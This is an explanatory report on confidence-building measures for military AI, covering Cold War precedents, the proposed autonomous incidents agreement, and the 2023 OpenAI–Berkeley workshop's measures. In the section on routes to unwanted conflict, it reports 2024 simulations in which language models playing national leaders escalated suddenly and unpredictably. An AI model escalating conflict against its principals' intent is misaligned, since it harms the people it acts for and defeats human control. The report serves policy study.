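# Confidence-building measures for military AI: the proposals and their relation to REAIM and the US Political Declaration

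## What are confidence-building measures, and why propose them for military AI?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are actions that states take, usually voluntarily, to lower the risk of a war that none of them wants. They work through information, communication or agreed conduct. Examples include advance notice of a missile test, a direct line between two capitals, and a rule against mock attacks on another navy's ships. The United States and the Soviet Union developed many of the early CBMs during the Cold War. Since 2020, scholars, at first mostly in the United States, have proposed adapting them to military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as sorting intelligence reports or steering uncrewed ships.

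Soon after the main academic proposals appeared, governments took up military AI in two settings. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and each produced a non-binding document. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, also non-binding, in February 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it (Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026).

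### Four kinds of measure

In a 1996 study, Marie-France Desjardins sorted CBMs into four kinds, and writers on military AI still use her list. The inventory of US–Russian agreements in *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) includes an example of each kind.

The first kind of measure is information-sharing and communication. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area, so that a test would not look like an attack. The second kind is inspections and observers. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, European states, Russia and the United States let foreign officers watch large exercises and make inspection visits. The third kind, "rules of the road", governs how forces behave when they meet, and the standard example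 is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Limits on readiness and operations are the fourth and most demanding kind. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their strategic missiles would no longer target each other's countries day to day. Nobody outside a missile base can see which target the guidance computer holds, and in 2020 Saradzhyan listed the status of that promise as unclear.

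CBMs differ from arms control in what states give up. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describe arms control in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) as agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, features of weapons or applications of them. A CBM normally doesn't limit a state's arsenal. The distinction is not always clear, however. A limit on operations comes close to a limit on use, and Saradzhyan classifies the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped the number of tanks and combat aircraft, as confidence-building.

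The difference matters because a state that has kept its weapons loses less if its rival cheats. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) writes that making the measures voluntary weakens implementation and verification but has at times made states more willing to take part. When the measures fail, she writes, it is usually because states apply them selectively, deceive others, or change course under a new government.

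### From the hotline to Helsinki

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 showed both superpowers how easily a confrontation could escalate beyond their control. Either might still choose to fight, but neither wanted a misunderstanding to start a nuclear war. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum creating a hotline between their leaders, which they first used in 1967, during the Six-Day War.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement answered a more everyday danger. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped one another, aircraft passed too close, and crews on both sides made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies' chiefs signed the agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Its terms, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises, were practical:

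- Ships had to take steps to avoid collision, keep out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic.
- Surveillance ships had to stay at a safe distance from the vessels they were watching.
- Crews had to use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near each other, and to tell nearby vessels when submarines were exercising.
- Neither side could simulate attacks on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
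- Each side gave notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on information about incidents, and delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working.

A 1973 protocol added a ban on simulated attacks against non-military ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct instead of fixed minimum distances, on the promise that they could return to the question of distances later.

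The term "confidence-building measures" (CBMs) entered diplomatic language in 1975, at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe in Helsinki. Under the first European CBMs, the conference's 35 participating states exchanged information on their military activities, announced them in advance and observed one another's.

### A mixed record

The number of naval incidents dropped substantially in the first decade of the 1972 agreement, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The annual review meeting seems to have contributed much to this drop. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts US Navy Secretary John Lehman telling reporters in 1983 that the Soviets stopped a pattern of harassment after the Americans raised it at the review, and that the Americans in turn changed how their pilots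 approached Soviet bombers.

The meetings also continued when relations were poor. In April 1980, a few months after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, the United States complained of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could then claim the agreement had been breached and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to seek redress for violations. The American delegation was in Moscow for the review two weeks later.

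It is harder to say how much credit the agreement deserves. The favourable testimony comes largely from naval officials and naval historians, and relations between the two governments were improving in 1972 anyway. Horowitz, who wants a counterpart for AI, writes that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly", which seems about right. Rules of the road help crews who want to avoid trouble, but they do little to stop deliberate intimidation. Ships of the two navies bumped again in the Black Sea in 1988. In April 2014 a Russian attack aircraft flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook*. The commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet later described the flight as a show of resolve, while President Putin called it hooliganism by the commanders and said that nobody had told him. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported that American admirals were still using the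 annual meeting to protest against close Russian passes.

Outside the US–Soviet relationship, CBMs have had even more mixed results. India and China had several for their disputed Himalayan border, but these did not prevent the clashes of 2020. Both sides did generally refrain from using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down. That inference is plausible, though it can't be tested. In Southeast Asia, the need for consensus has made it hard to settle contested issues in regional talks. Efforts in cyberspace are an awkward precedent for AI, because they also concern software. The major powers could not agree on basic definitions, and some wanted to keep their freedom of action.

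### The case for extending them to AI

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney set out an early version of the argument in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2020). They started from the problem that rival armed forces rely on implicit rules about what counts as a warning or a provocation, and a new technology can change those rules before anyone has seen it in combat. They argued that international dialogue could speed up learning that would otherwise have to wait for a war. They did not expect copies of Cold War measures to succeed, because the conditions that produced those measures no longer hold.

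In January 2021, Horowitz and Kahn proposed the idea to the incoming US administration in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*. They presented cooperation on military AI as compatible with American military leadership, since Washington could reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict and still compete. The CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre came out on the same day. In this body of work, the case for confidence-building measures rests on three claims.

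One reason to propose confidence-building measures rather than a ban is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to the computer or the combustion engine than to a missile. Horowitz told a panel in March 2021 that "it's not like we had arms control for electricity", according to the transcript of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Puscas likewise calls a blanket ban unfeasible. But states that cannot ban AI can still ban a particular use of it. Horowitz himself favours an agreement that humans must control nuclear launch decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on that principle in November 2024. Politics is as much an obstacle to these narrower treaties as technology. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR told the same panel that the prospects for binding rules were slim across all of arms control, and Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on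 Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes a deadlock.

Another claim is that verification, or checking whether a rival does what it promised, is harder for software than for nuclear missiles, which inspectors can physically measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Software has no such signature. The same aircraft can fly under remote control or choose its own route, and an update can switch it from one to the other overnight.

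This is a good reason to doubt that states could police a treaty on military AI. It is also a problem for CBMs, because a notice about software is no easier for a rival to check than a pledge about it. Horowitz answered on the panel that an unverified commitment can still have value. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime but helped to create a strong norm, although he conceded that the lack of verification has perhaps made violations more likely. Vignard added that waiting for technical means of verification would take years. Horowitz's argument is stronger for CBMs than for arms control, because a false notice would harm the recipient less than a secret arsenal would.

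The case for confidence-building measures rests mainly on the claim that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Armed forces that fear a rival will field AI systems first have a reason to cut short test and evaluation, the process of checking that a system works safely before it is fielded. All sides then end up with less reliable systems. Measures that reassure each side about the other's caution would, in principle, ease that pressure. Whether the shared interest is strong enough is an open question. Horowitz and Scharre concede that the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interests about conduct in cyberspace, and Horowitz adds that openness about AI systems might reveal capabilities or help an adversary make its own systems more effective. A government that wants to avoid accidental war could still decide that protecting this information matters more than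 reassuring its rivals.

### Three routes to an unwanted conflict

In *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures* (*The Washington Quarterly*, October 2021), Horowitz and Kahn identified three ways military AI could cause a conflict that leaders did not intend.

The simplest risk is malfunction. For example, an uncrewed aircraft patrolling a disputed mountain border might have navigation software trained on summer terrain. After heavy snow, the software could mistake one valley for another and steer the aircraft ten kilometres into the neighbouring country, which might shoot it down and send troops forward. Machine-learning systems are prone to this because they perform well in the conditions they were trained in and badly when conditions change.

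People can also cause escalation by misusing a system that works, which Horowitz and Kahn call inadvertent escalation. Suppose an intelligence staff has a program that predicts attacks from the movement of trains. In a crisis, a general feeds it reports about ships, accepts its alarming forecast without question and puts bombers on alert. The rival sees the bombers and puts its own on alert. Psychologists call the general's excessive trust in the machine automation bias. It killed people in 2003, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system trusted a mistaken identification and fired on friendly forces.

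Signalling can also fail, leaving the other side unable to tell what anyone intended. For example, an autonomous warship might have orders to shadow a foreign convoy when its government decides to recall it to reduce tensions. If the ship is out of radio contact, it will keep closing in as programmed, and the convoy's commander will have to guess whether this is a threat, a fault or an order that nobody could cancel. Human crews cause the same uncertainty, as the flight over the *Donald Cook* showed, but with software the commander may also doubt whether anyone intended the behaviour at all.

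Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that no AI system could follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" as a human officer can. Language models can now understand such guidance, but that doesn't ensure they will act on it. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations from 2024 in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five showed some escalation, at times suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and a simulation differs from a real chain of command, but a rival watching from outside would have been no better able than the experimenters to predict the escalation.

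The Cold War rules fit these situations poorly because their drafters assumed a crew. A Russian fighter once dumped fuel on an uncrewed American aircraft and flew across its path. *Uncrewed but Confident*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if people had been on board. This gap is one reason several of the proposals include a new agreement for autonomous systems.

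## Which measures were proposed for armed forces, and how would they work?

The agreement for autonomous systems is part of a longer list of measures in Horowitz and Scharre's January 2021 CNAS report. They offered the list for study and debate without endorsing every item, and explained what could go wrong with nearly all of them.

### Principles, talks and testing

The mildest measures require little more than a public statement. A government can publish principles for its own military AI, as the US Department of Defense did in early 2020 when it pledged to make its systems responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This shows other governments that senior officials have noticed the risks, and staff inside the ministry can cite the principles when they argue for caution. But a state that proclaims AI ethics while using AI for repression at home discredits itself, and may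 discredit the norm too.

Several states could go further and agree on a written code of conduct. Horowitz and Scharre had more doubts about this. A vague code might weaken momentum for more specific cooperation, and disputes over wording might push governments into rival forums, as they thought had happened in cyberspace. A country might also cut back its own programmes, believing that others were following the code, and be left vulnerable if they were cheating. They expected this to worry democracies most, since democracies are more likely to comply with what they sign.

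Track II dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet without representing their governments, carry almost no risk because the participants can't commit their governments to anything. That also limits what the dialogues can achieve, though some of the experts may later enter government. Direct talks between armed forces could do more. If one side sends an autonomous vessel into disputed waters, the other could ask through a private channel how it will behave, and neither would have to look tough for an audience at home. Both sides need such talks most when distrust is high, but they are also hardest to arrange then.

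Other measures are meant to counter the temptation to cut testing short. Defence leaders could publicly stress the importance of test and evaluation, publish descriptions of their procedures, or agree on international standards. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other states to conduct them but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. Governments could also sponsor joint civilian research on AI safety, much as the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975 brought American and Soviet space scientists together.

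If these measures succeed, they could all strengthen a rival, because a state that learns to test its systems properly will have weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing bureaucratic procedures and withholding technical methods, but they leave open whether a state should fear a reliable enemy system more than an accident-prone one. The answer probably depends on the system. Everyone gains if a rival's missile-warning software raises fewer false alarms, but few governments would want to help a rival's attack drones find their targets.

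### Markings, closed areas and nuclear limits

Armed forces could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal, so that anyone who meets one knows how far it acts on its own. Pilots already do something comparable when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Anyone can see a missile, but observers couldn't verify a system's software from a light that means "autonomous", and the owner could switch the light on or off at will. Even an accurate mark could be misread. Many systems change between modes, and operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding the automation in their own machines. A foreign crew would have less information than those operators did. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as ambiguity.

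States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that two countries claim. But incidents are usually most likely where governments have competing territorial claims, and a government that agrees to stay out may seem to be giving up its claim. The paper suggests that closed areas would work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

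One of the two measures on nuclear weapons is a promise by nuclear-armed states that a human will always make the decision to launch. This would rule out any "dead hand" that retaliates automatically after an attack has killed the leadership. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system of this kind, called Perimeter. The promise would prevent a malfunction from leading straight to a nuclear strike. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may see automatic retaliation as insurance, and without it might be quicker to strike first or to launch on a false alarm. Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating would do little harm to the other signatories, because states would mostly sign only if the promise matched what they already did. If so, the promise would do least to restrain the states most tempted by automation.

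The other nuclear measure would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other vehicles that are meant to return, but would not cover missiles. A crew on board can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or an intruder takes over the communications link. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a vehicle, which should make a ban easier to negotiate. But Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. A state might value such craft because they can stay aloft or hidden for long periods and so survive a first strike.

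### The autonomous incidents agreement

Later writers have developed the proposal for an international autonomous incidents agreement further than any other. Its main model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but Horowitz and Scharre also looked to maritime prize law, which European states developed mostly between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Captains of warships and privateers acted largely on their own at sea, so prize law settled in advance which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves, when a captain could seize cargo and how he had to treat a captured crew. Governments likewise have to decide how autonomous vessels should behave before sending them out.

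The proposed agreement would combine rules of conduct, mainly for the air and the sea, with advance information about deployments in disputed areas. Officers from each side would consult about questions that arose, possibly over a hotline during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would probably need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

Its main attraction is that rivals could check much of it from outside. If the rules required an uncrewed ship to stay a certain distance from foreign warships, a warship's crew could measure the distance by radar. They would not need to know whether a program or a remote operator had chosen the course, and the owner would not have to reveal its code. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying arms control agreements, but only for conduct that occurs often enough to observe. A hundred uneventful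 encounters would reveal little about how the same ship would react to gunfire.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that, if no agreement were available, a state could declare on its own that its autonomous ships and aircraft will never fire first but will fire back. If every state adopted this "shoot second" posture, no autonomous system would start a fight, and each state would have a reason to leave the others' systems alone. They compare the declaration to announcing that you will drive on the right, which gives others an interest in doing the same to avoid a crash.

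The comparison with traffic rules is limited because drivers can see which side of the road a car is on, while a rival can't observe a rule for returning fire until somebody shoots. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, lists such rules among the things that a rival cannot readily verify, and notes that an adversary might provoke an uncrewed system to see how it responds. A system instructed to fire only when attacked would also fire first if it mistook a collision or a flare for an attack. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge part of this problem. They write that commanders of crewed ships already have authority to defend themselves, but that giving this authority to a machine with poor judgement of context raises new dangers in a crisis.

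Following a rule may also put armed forces at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, prize law governed attacks on merchant ships, and submarines could obey it only by surfacing, where they were easy to attack. Submarines were extremely effective when they ignored the rules, so attempts to regulate them failed and led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre therefore prefer rules that are harmful to break. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. It isn't obvious how many rules for autonomous systems would work this way. Keeping a safe distance in peacetime is little disadvantage, but a small uncrewed submarine that had to announce its position would lose much of its military value.

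### The Reaper over the Black Sea

Kahn (2023) took up the proposal in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. She argued that armed forces have no established protocol for accidents involving autonomous systems, and that states need one that identifies who is responsible and gives both sides a way out of a confrontation. She thought the moment was right because the technology was mature enough to use but not yet fixed.

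Her opening example was the loss of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a surveillance drone, over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. Two Russian fighters harassed it for nearly half an hour, according to the part of the article that the Spanish-language site Almendron reproduces. They dumped fuel on it until one clipped its propeller, and its American operators had to crash it into the sea. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* cites an American official's count of 19 close passes before the collision. Russia's ambassador in Washington denied any contact, and Moscow complained that the drone had flown without transponders into airspace that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine. Russia later gave the pilots medals.

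The 1972 rules did not cover uncrewed aircraft, but Shugart concludes in his CNAS report that CBMs would probably not have prevented the collision with the drone anyway. The pilots' medals support this conclusion, since they suggest that the Russian government approved of the pilots' actions, whether or not it had ordered them.

A rule that covered uncrewed aircraft might still have helped afterwards. The United States could have protested against a specific breach at a regular meeting, as American and Soviet admirals did for decades. A rule on transponders would have given the two governments a common standard for judging Russia's complaint, though it would not have settled whether Russia could close the airspace. These modest benefits matter most when both governments want to contain a dispute, as they apparently did here. On the day of the incident, Responsible Statecraft (2023) reported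 that Washington had summoned the Russian ambassador but judged a wider crisis unlikely, although this appeared to be the first American aircraft that a Russian one had brought down since the Cold War.

The Reaper is also an odd example for an agreement about autonomy. Its operators directed every move, including the final crash, so nobody had to wonder whether its software had malfunctioned. The case shows a gap in the rules for uncrewed aircraft in general, but it is much less useful for understanding the harder situation that worried Kahn, in which an autonomous aircraft swerves into a fighter and its owner can't immediately explain why.

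### From an idea to draft rules

CNAS began drafting an autonomous incidents agreement in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written by a participant whose organisation had helped fund the work, describes a $100,000 grant to study such an agreement and a further $100,000 donation from a German fund for a workshop. Serving and former American officials and officers attended the workshop, along with diplomats, academics and experts from leading AI companies. It took place just after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

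The project covered all uncrewed systems, including those that a human steers from a distance. Outside observers cannot tell remotely piloted systems from autonomous ones, and many remotely piloted craft will probably need some autonomy for when an enemy jams their communications. Covering both made the rules easier to check and brought cases like the Reaper within their scope, but the rules no longer address autonomy directly.

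Shugart then compared existing agreements with what uncrewed systems do. He reported the main gaps in War on the Rocks:

- The US–China memorandum of 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships by its definitions. It tells commanders not to shine lasers at people, but has no equivalent rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.
- A 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft is ambiguous about how an uncrewed aircraft should avoid a collision, and offers little guidance for two uncrewed aircraft that meet.
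- The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies of several countries use, also leaves out uncrewed vessels and provides no means of communicating with them.

The definitions matter because it is unclear whether the 2014 memorandum protects vessels with no crew. It forbids each side to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. In 2016, Chinese forces seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. General maritime rules also have gaps for such vessels, since they require precautions such as a constant human lookout.

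Shugart's CNAS report recommends three steps, in order, to close the gaps. First, the United States would declare, preferably alongside countries such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed systems. Second, it would negotiate small amendments with China to the same effect. Third, it would seek a fuller agreement that would ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed platforms and require each side to warn the other when it loses control of one. That agreement would also let either side announce during a crisis that uncrewed systems in a particular area would operate unarmed.

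The United States "likely isn't giving away much" by starting alone, Shugart told Breaking Defense in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. A declaration might also put pressure on Beijing, and even without Chinese cooperation, American systems would add less to the confusion. Shugart concedes that China could become more suspicious of rules Washington had written first.

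Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a tabletop exercise at the workshop to test the options. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed vessels and aircraft in the area. Groups of participants considered how the crisis would unfold depending on which CBMs the two countries had adopted beforehand.

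The participants concluded that the measures were worth adopting even if China refused to join or broke its word. They also found that both sides might set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis. Leaders may want to use uncrewed systems because destroying one kills nobody. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to apply force or absorb a loss without going to war. His draft measures allow for this by letting either side exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from everything except the nuclear ban.

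An exercise like this can expose a weakness in a proposal, as it was meant to, but can't show how likely the weakness is to matter. The project's organisers chose the scenario and invited the players, most of whom seem to have been American, and nobody's career or country was at stake. If one group handled the crisis better than another, the reason might have been its members rather than its rules. The finding about full crises is credible mainly because it fits the older record of CBMs, which have done little to stop governments that wanted a confrontation. The endorsement of unilateral rules deserves less weight because the proposal's sponsors had assembled the people who gave it.

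### Trust first, or verification first?

Shugart's report advises negotiators to concentrate on what each side can check for itself. It sorts the possibilities roughly as follows.

| A rival can often check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Where an observable system is and how it moves | Whether software or a remote operator controls it |
| Whether some systems carry weapons | Whether those weapons are nuclear |
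| Markings and lights | How the system will respond to an attack |
| Radio broadcasts, by comparing them with other sensors | Which state or company operates it |
| Conduct in routine encounters | How many systems are in an area |

Two of the proposed measures do poorly by this standard. A rival can see a mark that signals autonomy but can't tell whether the mark is accurate, and Shugart's own proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed platforms depends on an item in the right-hand column.

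China and Western governments also disagree about verification. Shugart's account draws on *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022), a review of publicly available sources by a scholar at Carnegie China. Western governments usually hope that verification will gradually build trust, but Chinese experts, by this account, tend to see trust as a precondition for any verification. They think verification favors the stronger party, and some believe that the United States misused arms-control inspections to gain access to Soviet society. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

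Rules about visible behaviour avoid part of this dispute because they need no inspectors on anyone's territory. Some imbalance remains, since the state with better radar and satellites will see more violations. Beijing may also find some uncertainty useful, which is a deeper obstacle. Shugart writes that Chinese officials treat military hotlines as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, and that they deliberately raise the perception of risk to discourage American operations near China. If so, a measure that made encounters safer would reduce China's leverage.

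Chinese opinion varies, however. In a February 2020 *New York Times* article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for CBMs between the two countries, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. One officer's article isn't government policy, but it suggests that some people in the Chinese armed forces see value in the approach.

### What Horowitz still defends

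Horowitz worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and returned to the subject in his spring 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He still supports an autonomous incidents agreement and human control over nuclear launch, the latter as a statement of best practice if necessary. But he thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime, when governments that fear an accident have a reason to notify each other, and that some doubt about how autonomous a system is would always remain. He also expects states to be less willing to give up automatic retaliation if they are unsure their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

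Horowitz does not resolve how a state can be open without helping a rival, a problem he and Scharre had raised about testing five years earlier. He suggests that the easiest measures may be modern equivalents of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had told the 2021 CNAS panel that the United States gave this technology to the Soviet Union because both countries were safer if no rogue officer could fire a Soviet warhead. Horowitz admits that the AI equivalent remains technically unclear. Unlike a lock, which makes a warhead safer but no more destructive, most methods that prevent a machine-learning system from making mistakes also make it a better weapon.

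## What did the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop propose?

In 2023 OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, which OpenAI adapted for ChatGPT. The CNAS proposals, by contrast, concern ships, aircraft and missiles that armed forces own.

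Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations and then worked in groups to design possible CBMs. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues published the results in August 2023 as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. The 23 named authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Berkeley and several research institutes, and some other participants chose to remain anonymous.

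The proceedings describe measures that the participants thought worth trying, but do not test them. The document includes a disclaimer that its claims do not represent the views of any author's employer, so it doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything. None of the named authors worked for a Chinese or Russian institution, which is a gap in a set of measures meant to reassure rivals.

### Why foundation models change the problem

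A government that negotiates about foundation models is mostly making promises about private companies' products, whereas a navy can negotiate about its own ships. For this reason, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that companies carry out some of the measures themselves.

Developers also often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. An agreement that listed dangerous abilities would soon be out of date. The workshop proceedings favor CBMs partly because states can start with small, non-binding measures and make them more specific as they learn more.

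Many military uses of these models are not weapons. UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deal with weapons, so they don't cover a program that summarises intelligence reports, even though a detail the program invents could lead a commander to attack.

Horowitz's concern that a safer weapon is usually a better one may also be less of a problem with foundation models. Shoker and colleagues point out that companies research performance and safety separately. Knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to explain how to build a bomb is a safeguard, and a company can publish its method for the safeguard without making anyone's model more capable. The argument works for refusals and for labels on AI-made content, but it is weaker for reliability, because a model whose summaries contain fewer invented details is also more useful to the army that owns it.

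### What a company can do alone

A company can publish a system card, a document on a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A foreign government can read the card without access to the model, and the card need not reveal enough for anyone to copy the model. The workshop proceedings propose that cards for military systems cover the danger that operators will rely on the system too much, which would help outsiders interpret an accident. The proceedings cite a 2021 UN report that described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon. Specialists argued for a long time about how far the drone had acted on its own.

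However, outsiders cannot easily check a card. Companies often describe the base model and then release a version with further safety training, so an independent tester is not examining the model the card describes. A rival state may also exaggerate or understate its model's abilities. The workshop therefore proposed joint testing to back up the cards. But few armed forces would want to publish the weaknesses of a system they were about to use. A less revealing option, available only to governments, is to name the officials who must approve a worrying system before anyone buys or uses it.

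Companies can also label what their models produce. A provenance record uses cryptography to tie an image or video to information about its origin and later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops standards for such records. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as improbable sequences of words that a model inserts in text and a detector can find later. In a crisis, these tools could help a government decide whether a recording of a foreign leader is real. In March 2022, for example, a fake video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender.

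Watermarks are easy to remove, though. Paraphrasing can erase one from a text, and JPEG compression can destroy some of those in images. Forgers can also add a watermark to authentic content, which could make a president's genuine warning look fake. And the states most likely to spread forgeries have the least reason to mark them, because, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* notes, states often choose a technology because others can't trace its use. The paper suggests that a state could commit on its own to using provenance tools in its diplomacy. That seems the most useful version, because a government that reliably marks its real statements helps others spot false ones without the forger's cooperation.

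The last measure in this group is sharing datasets and evaluations (tests of a model's abilities and safeguards). Companies could exchange examples of requests that a model should refuse, including requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and then judge their models by a common standard. Small developers would gain most because they can't afford large teams of outside experts.

American export rules restrict what companies may tell foreigners about some weapons-related technology. Many companies therefore test only with information the rules don't cover, so a shared test may leave out some of the most dangerous material. Refusals also protect only against dangers somebody has already identified. If a model devised a new toxic compound, no existing dataset would include it.

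### What needs governments

In joint red teaming, people from several organisations try to draw harmful or unexpected behaviour out of a model. This takes little knowledge of machine learning, so diplomats and military officers could take part and see the risks for themselves. Table-top exercises like the one Schneider ran for CNAS could also show rivals how the other side would respond in a crisis. Companies can test one another's models, but rival states are unlikely to run exercises together unless their governments agree.

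The workshop proceedings suggest adding foundation models to Locked Shields, an annual cyber exercise hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, which more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. They also suggest that UNIDIR could run an exercise. Locked Shields shows that many countries can organise something of this size together, but because it is a NATO event, it provides little evidence of whether China or Russia would join one. The proceedings acknowledge that even simulations are hard to arrange where trust is low.

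#### Hotlines and the balloon crisis

A crisis hotline would let one government ask another who, or what, had caused an alarming event. The workshop proceedings use Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians, to show why that can be hard to answer. According to the proceedings, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of another American ship, the *Sides*, correctly judged that it was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and didn't pass on his view. Aegis later corrected its identification, but the crew of the *Vincennes* kept to the first one. A foreign government would have struggled to distinguish the software's errors from the people's.

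A hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as happened in February 2023 during the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon that crossed the United States. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterparts, and the People's Liberation Army refused to take the call. Researchers offered several explanations at the time. One was that the Chinese military sees CBMs and transparency as a disadvantage because they make increasingly bold American behaviour seem normal. Another was that Chinese officers want above all to avoid blame for a mistake, and so are reluctant to bring bad news to a superior.

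These explanations imply different remedies. If officers fear blame, clear orders from the top about who answers the telephone might help. If, as Shugart also reported, Beijing thinks that easy communication encourages American operations near its coast, better equipment or procedures will change nothing. Workshop participants thought a hotline may work only when both sides already agree that the risks are serious and that CBMs reduce them. They hoped exercises and shared incident reports could build such agreement first, though both also need some trust.

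#### Sharing reports of incidents

Participants proposed a shared database of international security incidents involving foundation models, with attention to unusual weaknesses and unexpected behaviour. Airlines, hospitals and cybersecurity teams already share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Public databases of AI incidents also existed, but as of April 2023 they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. The workshop proceedings discuss this idea alongside Horowitz and Scharre's autonomous incidents agreement.

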